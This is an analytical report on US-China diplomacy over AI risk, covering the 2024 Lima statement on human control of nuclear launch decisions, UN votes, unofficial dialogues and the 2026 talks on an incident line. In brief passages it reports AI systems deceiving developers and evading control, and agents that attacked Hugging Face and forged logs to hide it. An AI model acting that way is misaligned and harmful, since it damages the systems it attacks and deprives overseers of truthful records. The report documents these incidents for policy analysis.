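GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports that the agreement followed months of resistance. Sullivan writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, which would mean the two governments were already discussing the subject before Woodside. If so, the November 2023 newspaper report of an imminent pledge was wrong about the timing and scope but may have been based on real negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander's claim that the governments negotiated only over when and where to make the announcement is harder to reconcile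 with Sullivan's account. The missing words suggest that they also had to find a text China would accept.

### From the sensor to the launch

How much the statement covers depends on what "the decision to use nuclear weapons" means. A nuclear launch in response to an apparent attack involves roughly six steps. The details differ between the two countries, and China publishes little about its procedures.

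| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima statement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight | Pick out faint signals from a mass of data | No |
| Warning | Officers or computers identify a possible attack and alert commanders | Classify the objects as missiles within seconds | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and who launched it | Combine sensor data with intelligence and estimate the probability of an attack | No |
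| Options | Advisers present possible responses to the leader, including waiting | Draft the options, predict the enemy's reaction and recommend a response | No |
| Order | The leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Make the choice in the leader's place | Yes, a human must decide |
| Execution | Commanders authenticate and transmit the order, and crews launch the weapons | Route messages, assign targets or operate the launch equipment | Only in part: it rules out a launch that no human has ordered |

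Execution is the least clear case. Letting a machine launch a missile on its own would plainly break the commitment. If a president gives a valid order and software carries it out, a human has still made the decision, so the statement seems to allow it. The 2022 promise is stricter because it also covers executing the decision.

AI is most likely to be useful to a military in the first four steps, which also shape what the leader believes. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. After the officers have done their work, a president might have only a few minutes left to decide. If an AI system reported an attack with 98 per cent confidence and recommended immediate retaliation, the president might agree without having time to check. A human would have made the decision, as the Lima statement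 requires, but everything the president knew about the attack would have come from the AI system.

A false alarm in the Soviet Union shows how much can depend on the earlier steps. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was wrong and told his superiors so. The cause was sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no authority to order a nuclear strike, but it was his job to report whether the warning was real. A government could give that job to an AI system today without breaking the Lima commitment, as long as a human higher up still gave the order. This would be much harder to justify under the 2022 promise, because a judgement like Petrov's is critical to informing the decision.

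The Lima statement suits the American military because it allows AI to advise on the use of nuclear weapons but leaves the decision to humans. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of US nuclear forces, said AI could help leaders make better decisions but must never make those decisions for them.

Some accounts make the Lima statement sound much broader. The Los Angeles Times reports that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of the "command and control" of nuclear weapons. That term includes the sensors, the communications and the staff who advise the leader, so such an agreement would cover every step in the table. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes an agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems,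 which could also be read too broadly. Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024) is closer to the text, describing an agreement that humans rather than AI should make decisions about using the weapons.

### Was it a cheap promise?

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Sullivan himself. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI, and he later wrote that one could hardly find a reasonable person in favour of it. The United States had already promised more two years before the statement. Xi has spent much of his time in power tightening the Communist Party's control of the armed forces, and it is hard to imagine him letting software decide on a nuclear war. If neither government intended to build a machine that could launch nuclear weapons on its own, the statement did not require either to change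 anything.

Agreeing to the statement evidently had drawbacks for Beijing, since the negotiations took more than a year. Sullivan has an interest in making his own achievement look difficult, but China's refusal in Seoul does not depend on his word. By his account, the drawbacks were diplomatic and concerned China's relations with Moscow and its willingness to go along with an American proposal. Nothing suggests that China gave up a weapon or a plan, so the statement could be hard to obtain and still have little effect on how either military operates.

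Defenders of the Lima statement put more weight on the precedent. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Lima was "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could do something together on AI. In Lima, he had described the long-term danger as two nuclear powers having advanced AI but being unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in these fields. Sandia's report calls the overall results of the talks modest, but it also treats Lima as the most significant advance.

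This argument has some merit. Once Xi had publicly endorsed the principle, Chinese officials could discuss it with less fear of going beyond their leader's position. American negotiators also had an agreed sentence they could try to extend, for instance by asking whether a human should confirm every warning of an attack before it reaches the president. That would have been a more concrete subject than the runaway AI the Chinese delegates reportedly dismissed in Geneva.

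Sullivan did not promise that the two governments would build on the Lima statement. "I'm not projecting that there will be further steps," he said there. The sentence the two presidents agreed on left the harder questions about warning and advice to later talks, but none were scheduled. The two governments announced nothing further on AI and nuclear weapons in the Biden administration's last two months. The nearest later equivalent is Bessent's statement on military decisions, made under Trump, which China has not confirmed.

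### What the Trump administration inherited

In their Lima readouts, the two governments listed several channels they wanted to keep open. The White House called for continued use of diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial and financial channels. The Chinese foreign ministry's list of valuable dialogue mechanisms covered the diplomatic and security teams, the two militaries, trade and finance. Neither list includes AI, which both governments mentioned among the areas where they had made progress since Woodside.

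When Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the Biden administration had no standing mechanism for AI talks to hand over. The Chinese side had called Geneva the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, but the dialogue had no secretariat, no regular timetable and no date for its next session. The August agreement to meet "at an appropriate time" was still open, and Trump's officials could decide whether to take it up. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times opinion article from September 2026, describes a "two-year halt" in official AI safety talks. Biden was in office for the first eight months after Geneva.

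The American side of the talks had also depended on a few people around Biden. Sullivan, who had handled the subject with Wang, left with the president, while Xi and Wang stayed in office. Tarun Chhabra, who had led the Geneva delegation with Center, also left with Biden. Chhabra had run the technology directorate at the National Security Council. The Biden team had created that directorate "from whole cloth", as Sullivan recalls in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, and a new president can reorganise the council's staff as he likes. Center had been only the acting envoy for emerging technology at the State Department, and he later moved to Johns Hopkins University.

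In its commentary on the Geneva talks of May 2024, RSIS warned that a Trump administration might suspend the AI dialogue. Xi said in Lima that he was ready to work with Biden's successor. When Sullivan was asked there whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, he answered, "No, obviously not." In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says he found the future of American policy on China "deeply unpredictable" as he left office, because Trump had always believed that he could make deals with strong leaders.

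Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue. He said they took a far more relaxed view of the technology and "didn't seem particularly interested".

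## The period without official AI talks (January 2025 to April 2026)

According to China, the two governments had agreed in August 2024 to hold a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time. They held no official talks on AI risks in the first fifteen months of Trump's second term, although neither announced that it had ended the dialogue. Washington rewrote its AI policy during this time, and Beijing proposed a new international organisation for AI. Scholars and scientists from the two countries kept meeting.

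### New priorities in Washington

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Among other things, Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later, Trump signed his own order, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

The talks with China were based on what the presidents had agreed at Woodside, so the revocation didn't cancel them, but it left American officials with less to discuss. In Geneva, each delegation had explained how its government managed the risks of AI. An American delegation in early 2025 would have had to explain that its government had just dropped its main reporting requirement and had not decided what should replace it.

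In February 2025 France hosted an AI summit in Paris, a successor to the one Britain had organised at Bletchley. China and about sixty other participants signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The declaration was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. Little of it dealt with catastrophic risks, so the United States was not rejecting a promise on nuclear or biological weapons when it declined to sign. Britain complained that the text did not adequately address national security.

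Vice-President JD Vance's speech in Paris is better evidence of what the new administration thought. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes, a warning plainly aimed at China. The Biden administration had gone to Geneva to discuss AI safety with China, but Vance was sceptical both of focusing on safety and of working with China.

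In June the Department of Commerce changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept working with American companies on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also told to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, and that autumn it published an evaluation critical of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The American experts best qualified to compare testing methods with China were now also testing Chinese products for weaknesses. They could still have taken part in talks, but Chinese officials would have had more reason to distrust their questions.

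The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan addressed several of the dangers raised during the Geneva period, calling for government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. In foreign policy, it called for exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly and countering Chinese influence in international bodies, but it did not propose talks with Beijing.

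The administration was therefore less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech suggests. An official who wanted to discuss AI and biological weapons with China could have cited the plan's section on biosecurity, but officials had no instruction to raise the subject with China.

### China's plan for global governance

Three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. The Chinese government released a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day.

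Much of the Chinese plan is about development. It calls for international cooperation on computing infrastructure, data, open-source software and training for people in poorer countries, and it gives the United Nations a central role. Its safety section calls for risk assessment, a system for testing AI, information sharing about threats, and arrangements for responding to emergencies.

These last proposals resemble what American and Chinese officials discussed in New York in September 2026. But the plan was addressed to the whole world and did not specify which threats governments should report or to whom, so it is hard to tell how much Beijing would have told Washington about an accident at a Chinese laboratory.

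China would have a leading role in the new organisation, which was its own creation, and countries without large AI companies would have an obvious reason to join. The Trump administration had just promised to counter Chinese influence in such institutions, so it was unlikely to discuss AI risks there. China preferred to discuss these risks in large international bodies, which the United States distrusted. Direct talks would have avoided this problem, but the two governments were not holding any.

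### The telephone calls and Busan

Trump and Xi spoke by telephone several times in 2025 and early 2026. In public, the two governments emphasised trade, TikTok, Taiwan and the war in Ukraine, and neither reported AI risk as a main subject.

Trump and Xi met in person on 30 October 2025 in Busan, South Korea. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions AI once. Xi said there was "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases. He added that the responsible departments should strengthen their dialogue.

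Xi was offering cooperation on AI, as he had at Woodside, and the remark about departments left room for official talks. But the Chinese account doesn't mention the dangers of AI, human control or nuclear weapons, and it doesn't report a reply from Trump about AI. Its passage on what the two presidents agreed mentions the economy, trade, energy and "other fields".

*Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025), a summary by the news service MLex, says both sides agreed to expand exchanges in areas such as AI. In the Chinese text, Xi only suggested this. On the scale of firmness used for these contacts, AI at Busan counts as a topic raised by one side.

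The White House's fact sheet on the Busan meeting described a trade deal covering rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and port fees. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had also talked about chips, but neither government reported that the two men had discussed accidents involving AI systems.

### Did Trump keep the Lima commitment?

The administration does not appear to have mentioned the Lima statement publicly during these months, but it did reaffirm the older, broader American promise on the same subject.

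On 31 October 2025, the day after the Busan meeting, France read out a joint statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of itself, Britain and the United States. In this *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three countries repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

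This is the wording used in 2022. An administration that keeps this promise will also keep the one made in Lima, at least for its own forces.

For China, however, the two statements are not equivalent, because Biden had made the Lima statement with Xi, whereas the Trump administration made this one with two American allies and did not refer to Lima. The three governments also criticised an unnamed nuclear-weapon state for a "significant and opaque build-up", which can only mean China. Chinese diplomats could infer from this statement that American policy on human control had not changed, but not that Trump considered himself party to an understanding with Xi.

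A separate US *Explanation of vote* (2025), dated the same day, names China and accuses it of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. It says that neither China nor Russia has engaged in meaningful arms control, and asks other countries to encourage both to talk to Washington. It also says that Trump "wants to restrict nuclear weapons". So the administration wanted to negotiate with China about nuclear weapons, but it did not connect this with AI in this statement.

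### The UN vote on AI and nuclear weapons

In the joint statement, the three allies explained why they had voted against a new resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico had submitted the draft, according to the UN General Assembly's records.

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, demands that humans keep "control and oversight" over these systems. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on its own. It gives two main reasons for concern: AI could shorten the time for a decision and distort the information behind it, and AI systems have technical weaknesses, such as false outputs and vulnerability to intrusion.

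The preamble takes note of the Lima statement and urges other countries to make similar declarations. It says the statement was made in the context of military AI, so most UN members had now endorsed the interpretation Sullivan gave reporters in Lima.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to a United Nations press summary. China, India and Pakistan abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* points out that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

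Washington and Beijing gave different reasons. The United States and its two allies said the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. According to a United Nations transcript of the committee meeting, the Chinese delegate said the resolution had commendable elements but overemphasized the dangers of military AI. He also objected that it touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command and control and did not address the legitimate concerns of nuclear-armed states.

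China also abstained when the committee voted separately on two paragraphs. One described the technical weaknesses of AI systems, and the other put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Pakistan also abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted for both paragraphs.

The two countries' stated policies suggest that China was no more willing than the United States to keep humans in charge, even though China abstained and the United States voted no. The United States, when it voted, repeated a promise of human control that covers warning, advice and execution, while China's position covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's objection also fits its traditional secrecy about its arsenal.

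China's explanation was probably the more discouraging for future talks. Any extension of the Lima statement would have to start with the warning and advisory systems it left out, which China had just described as too sensitive for the resolution. China might say more in private to one other government, but there were no such talks to test this. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put the principle of human control into practice.

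The United States objected on more general grounds to another resolution that autumn, on military AI as a whole. It had supported a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 it was one of five countries to vote no in committee, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare 2025: *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association's magazine, connects this position with Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI.

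The resolution encouraged governments to address the risks and opportunities of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026, but it did not give the UN control over anything. The United States complained that this could be the start of a global system of control. In the same explanation, however, it welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Bilateral talks with China would have met that description, so the administration could resume them later without contradicting what it had said in New York.

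### Meetings without the governments

Unofficial dialogues had never depended on the Geneva talks, and some predated them. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started a dialogue on AI and security in 2019, during Trump's first term. Its leading figures were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings.

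In 2020 Fu and Allen published a joint essay on how the two countries could reduce the military risks of AI. The two institutions later produced a glossary of AI terms. The glossary addresses an obstacle, since the two countries define terms such as "autonomous weapon" differently.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists rather than former diplomats and generals. Participants have included the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who were both born in Britain, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development, such as that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

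The group met in Shanghai in July 2025, around the time of Li Qiang's speech. Its statement said that some AI systems had already shown signs of deceiving their developers and evading their control. It called on governments to require safety evidence from companies that build the most advanced models, and to agree on verifiable red lines.

Scientists from both countries also attended an April 2025 conference in Singapore that the Singaporean government supported. They included researchers from leading American companies, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing the risks of AI, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release.

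These documents show that Chinese and American experts can agree on fairly detailed descriptions of the danger, including loss of control, which the Chinese delegates in Geneva had reportedly dismissed as academic. They are weaker evidence of what the governments would accept, because scientists who travel to a conference on AI safety are likely to be already worried about the risks. Yao has standing in China, but neither he nor Bengio can order Chinese or American companies to hand over their test results.

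Unofficial participants also lack much of the information that official talks would need. A retired general can explain how a command post used to work, but usually doesn't know which AI tools his successors have installed. Even when a group produces a useful proposal, an official must be willing to adopt it, and for most of 2025 few people in the White House seemed to be looking for ideas about AI talks with China.

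### Which subjects are safe to discuss?

When American or Chinese researchers explain how to make a model safer, they may also help the other country's laboratories make their models more capable. Two papers from 2025 looked for topics on which rivals could cooperate with less of this risk.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the United States and China to find common ground. The researchers read the documents in their original languages and recorded which risks each one mentioned and which remedies it proposed. They found considerable overlap in concerns about the transparency and reliability of AI systems. They also found support in both countries' documents for involving many groups in governance and using AI to improve safety.

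This method is good at finding subjects that officials could raise without going beyond their governments' public positions, but it can't show whether they would say anything useful. Both governments can call for reliable AI yet be unwilling to tell each other how often their own systems fail. Policy documents can also go out of date quickly, as Biden's executive order did when Trump revoked it four months before the paper appeared.

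*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reviews why rivals have cooperated on other strategic technologies and how American and Chinese scientists already work together on AI. It then compares four areas of technical safety research by the risk that working on them with a rival would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

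Research on verification and shared protocols was found to be the most suitable. Verification here means ways of checking a claim about an AI system, for example that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size. Engineers from both countries could design such a check together without showing each other their models. A protocol might specify whom a company informs, and in what order, when it loses track of an AI agent. Writing such a protocol reveals little about how the agent works.

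Cooperating on tests for dangerous knowledge is more difficult. If American experts wrote questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus more contagious, sharing them would show a Chinese counterpart which steps American specialists consider hardest, and might help a weapons programme as much as a safety team. The paper identifies tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as an area where cooperation could leak information important to national security.

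The safest subjects in the two papers are therefore not always the most urgent. User transparency is easy to discuss, but it has little to do with a pandemic or a nuclear false alarm. Verification is more useful, but methods for it have limited value until the governments reach an agreement.

A narrower exchange on testing, like the one MacCarthy and Schonander later proposed, might still be possible. Officials could describe who runs a biological test, at what stage of development, and what happens when a model fails, while keeping the test questions secret. A Chinese expert would learn whether American companies delay releasing a model that fails, but not how to make a virus.

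## The return to talks, from the Beijing summit to New York (April to September 2026)

Until the spring of 2026, officials in Washington and Beijing had little reason to take up such ideas. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and a month later Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments should talk about AI. Senior officials did not discuss the subject until four months after that, during a day of trade negotiations in New York.

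### What Mythos changed

Mythos can find unknown flaws in software, and whoever learns of one first can use it to break in before anyone fixes it. Anthropic withheld the model to stop hackers from exploiting it, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access to technology, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank. Her account appears in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a set of short commentaries published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. She says Beijing then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving Chinese telecom networks, infrastructure and logistics systems exposed.

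For example, Mythos might find a flaw in software that runs mobile networks in both countries. An American operator with access to the model could find and fix the flaw in its own network, while a Chinese operator without access might not learn of it until the software's maker released a fix or an attacker used it. Lee thinks this gave Beijing an incentive to support common practices on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

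This is an outside analyst's interpretation, but it is consistent with what Chinese authorities did over the following months. By July they were considering limits on foreign access to the most powerful Chinese models, amid concern about what Mythos could do for hackers, according to Reuters' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*. Around the beginning of September, China's internet regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", according to Reuters' *US, China may discuss AI safety in September ahead of Trump-Xi summit*. Americans who had been in Geneva said their Chinese counterparts had dismissed that danger as academic.

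Lee writes that Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead and will probably write new rules while speeding up deployment. Beijing did not conclude that AI should develop more slowly.

The Trump administration had changed its tone too. Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February 2025. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Bessent told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model", according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. He said the government's task was to let companies keep innovating while maintaining safety.

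Paul Triolo, writing in the same DigiChina collection as Lee, suggested that Washington consider including China in arrangements to use such models for defence. This would directly address the fear of exposure, but attackers could use the same models to find flaws to exploit. The proposals later reported from Washington were much more limited.

Each side also told its own public that the other had entered the talks out of weakness. Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was why China wanted to talk about guardrails. In July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had sought the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July, according to Asia Times (2026).

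The Chinese version doesn't fit the dates, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months before the conference. Bessent's version depends on how one measures the lead. Fudan University cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Arena scores are weak evidence of how well either model can hack. Mythos better explains the timing because it appeared just before the summit and worried both governments, whichever was ahead.

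### What the Beijing summit produced

Trump and Xi held their formal talks in Beijing on 14 May 2026. That day Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol" on good practice in AI, which was meant to keep models out of the hands of non-state actors.

Bessent seems to have meant a set of agreed procedures rather than a treaty. He didn't say which models the protocol would cover or what companies would have to do. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can check its customers and guard against theft, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once the weights are public. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a strict protocol could have required large changes from their developers.

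Fudan University gives a more favourable reading, arguing that the focus on non-state actors moved the conversation away from military rivalry and towards a threat that both governments could accept as shared. The same analysis notes a less promising remark by Bessent, who said in an interview reported by Reuters that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" on AI models and then take them to the rest of the world. The Chinese government wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance, so it is unlikely to accept that as the basis for a common protocol.

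Trump was more tentative than his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. On the flight home, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 15 May whether the two sides had made concrete progress on AI, the ministry expressed general support for open and inclusive AI development, according to Geopolitechs' *What Did the Trump–Xi Summit Actually Achieve?* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded the same day that the visit had yielded few specific public commitments. On AI, its *Trump Wraps China Visit* (2026) reports only what Bessent had said.

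The White House published its written summary, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), on 17 May. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, and China's renewal of registrations for more than 400 American beef facilities. It does not mention AI. This suggests that the White House did not yet regard the AI protocol as an achievement worth putting in writing. It doesn't prove that the presidents had agreed on nothing else, because the White House wrote the document to promote deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

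Two days later China confirmed part of what Bessent had announced. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily briefing, said that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke in general terms of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention a protocol or non-state actors. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) adds that both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, but this is the newspaper's own description.

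Trump and Xi did not sign an AI pact in Beijing, contrary to some claims. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue, although the American side confirmed this in interviews and not in the White House's summary. Only Bessent announced a protocol. Formally, this was slightly weaker than the result at Woodside in 2023, when both governments included the AI talks in their written readouts.

It was also unclear whether the two governments were reviving the Geneva dialogue or starting a new one. Fudan University calls the agreement a resumption and says that the second round of the earlier talks was never put on the agenda after Trump took office. In the English reports of Guo's remarks, the leaders agreed to "hold" or "launch" a dialogue, with no mention of Geneva.

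### A summer of preparation

Bessent said in May that meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks", which meant by July at the latest. On 21 July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. Its five sources said the dates were not final, and some said preparations were still at an early stage. One expected Chinese authorities to spend another month on internal discussions before choosing which ministries to send.

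Neither government publicly explained the delay, but there was friction between them over the summer. In June Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its K3 model partly on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation. Washington was also considering restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

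But Beijing appears to have wanted the talks. According to Reuters' sources, Chinese officials repeatedly stressed their importance in preparatory meetings and saw them as a major goal for the September summit. This was a marked change from 2024, when Sullivan thought China's leaders felt much less urgency than the Americans.

On 5 September, Reuters published the first details of the American agenda, all from one anonymous source:

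- cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI
- a request that AI laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks
- concern about a future Chinese model with Mythos's hacking abilities
- complaints about the distillation of American models

Cooperation on monitoring could be practical. If a Chinese telecom company saw an AI agent probing its network from rented servers in Virginia, Chinese officials could ask Washington to find out who was running it, and American officials could make the same request about an attack from servers in China. Neither government would have to reveal how its country's best models work, though each might have to admit that an attack had succeeded.

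The self-policing proposal matched the administration's approach at home. In June Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models before their release, but by September the government had not published the criteria. Self-policing is weak because a company can only report what it notices. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide the attack by forging logs.

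Distillation, by contrast, concerned the alleged taking of American technology, an accusation Beijing rejects as groundless. By raising it, American negotiators risked turning a discussion of common dangers into one about each other's conduct, much as the Chinese delegation had done with the chip controls in Geneva.

Chinese officials did not publish an agenda, so what is known of Beijing's aims comes from analysts and people briefed on the preparations. Analysts told Reuters in July that China's priorities were Mythos, how the United States would control the release of future frontier models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in September that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. A blog connected to Chinese state media insisted that any limits on frontier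 AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

The analysts' list does not include the export controls on chips, China's main complaint in Geneva, but Beijing had not necessarily accepted them. When a reporter asked about the controls during the May summit, the foreign ministry said it had repeatedly stated its position.

One of Reuters' sources said China wanted technical rather than political discussions of AI. The Americans say they had wanted the same in Geneva.

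The two sides' agendas had more in common than in 2024. The United States worried about a Chinese equivalent of Mythos and China about Mythos itself, and both wanted to know how the other decided when such a model was safe to release. An exchange on testing procedures would have helped answer that question. Triolo did not expect the first meeting to solve any major problems but thought the two sides might try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

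The two governments also agreed that AI development should not slow down. In September 2026, executives and employees at American AI companies were calling for slower development. The Trump administration rejected the idea because it did not want to lose ground to China. The Chinese foreign ministry also rejected it and warned against "fear-mongering", according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Curi and Caputo, 2026). A joint pause was therefore not a realistic subject for the talks.

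Officials did some of the groundwork at G20 meetings in the United States. On 1 September Kratsios told reporters in North Carolina that he had had a "great" meeting with Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, on the sidelines of an innovation summit. Reuters did not report what they discussed. The two would have been natural partners for a technical dialogue, and one source said they might attend the main talks. Bessent described his own exchanges on AI with Chinese officials that week as "limited".

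At the innovation summit, China also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed agreement that discourages governments from writing regulations specifically for AI. This is hard to reconcile with the reported Chinese worry that American regulation was too weak, unless Beijing distinguishes between AI in general and the few most powerful models.

Unofficial contacts also helped. Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who co-chairs the Track 2 dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts about American proposals, according to one of Reuters' sources. A go-between can tell each government what the other is likely to refuse before either has to make a formal proposal. Around the end of August, participants in a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing, including the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, also discussed guardrails.

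The sources in Reuters' report of 5 September expected talks exclusively on AI in mid-September, but a White House official said in the same report that "there is currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". Fifteen days later, Bessent discussed AI with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, at a meeting that was not exclusively about AI. The official may have been right about the plans on 5 September, or may have meant that no meeting would be devoted to AI.

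### What Bessent and He discussed in New York

On 16 September, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing how to avoid "shared risks" and a "bifurcation of our two systems", and that he expected to cover both open-weight and closed models. Axios's sources said the meetings in New York would also deal with trade, rare earths and other economic issues.

The delegations met on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of the bank JPMorgan Chase. The talks lasted about eight hours according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, or twelve according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. No report specifies how much of that time went to AI. Besides Bessent and He, the participants included Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator.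 Bessent and He also spoke one-on-one.

Bessent told reporters that evening that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for incidents affecting national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and said the two sides had agreed to set up a dialogue and meet again. Greer said export controls had not been on the agenda in the AI discussions, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China's account was a single Xinhua sentence about dialogues on "AI-related issues", which neither confirmed nor contradicted the American statements.

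On Monday morning, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an "incident line", and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, as Lawder and Heavey (2026) reported in *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. On Sunday he had called the incident line an American proposal. Since he said that the agreement dated from Sunday's talks, he was probably describing the same conversation more confidently. A consultant quoted in ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) had already called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome", although in the same article Bessent says only that his side had proposed it. Later that week, the two governments announced both a dialogue and an incident channel.

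The May protocol had made less progress. Bessent had announced procedures that month for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, but on Monday he said that "we want to start discussing protocols", so that the two governments could begin by agreeing on the leading dangers. His examples were uncontrollable agents and non-state actors. According to Qazinform, he also mentioned cyber and biological weapons.

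Bessent also said that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. He told CNBC that the laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". This is consistent with the proposal that they police themselves, but the American government did not publicly answer China's question about how it would control the release of frontier models.

### Was it the first round?

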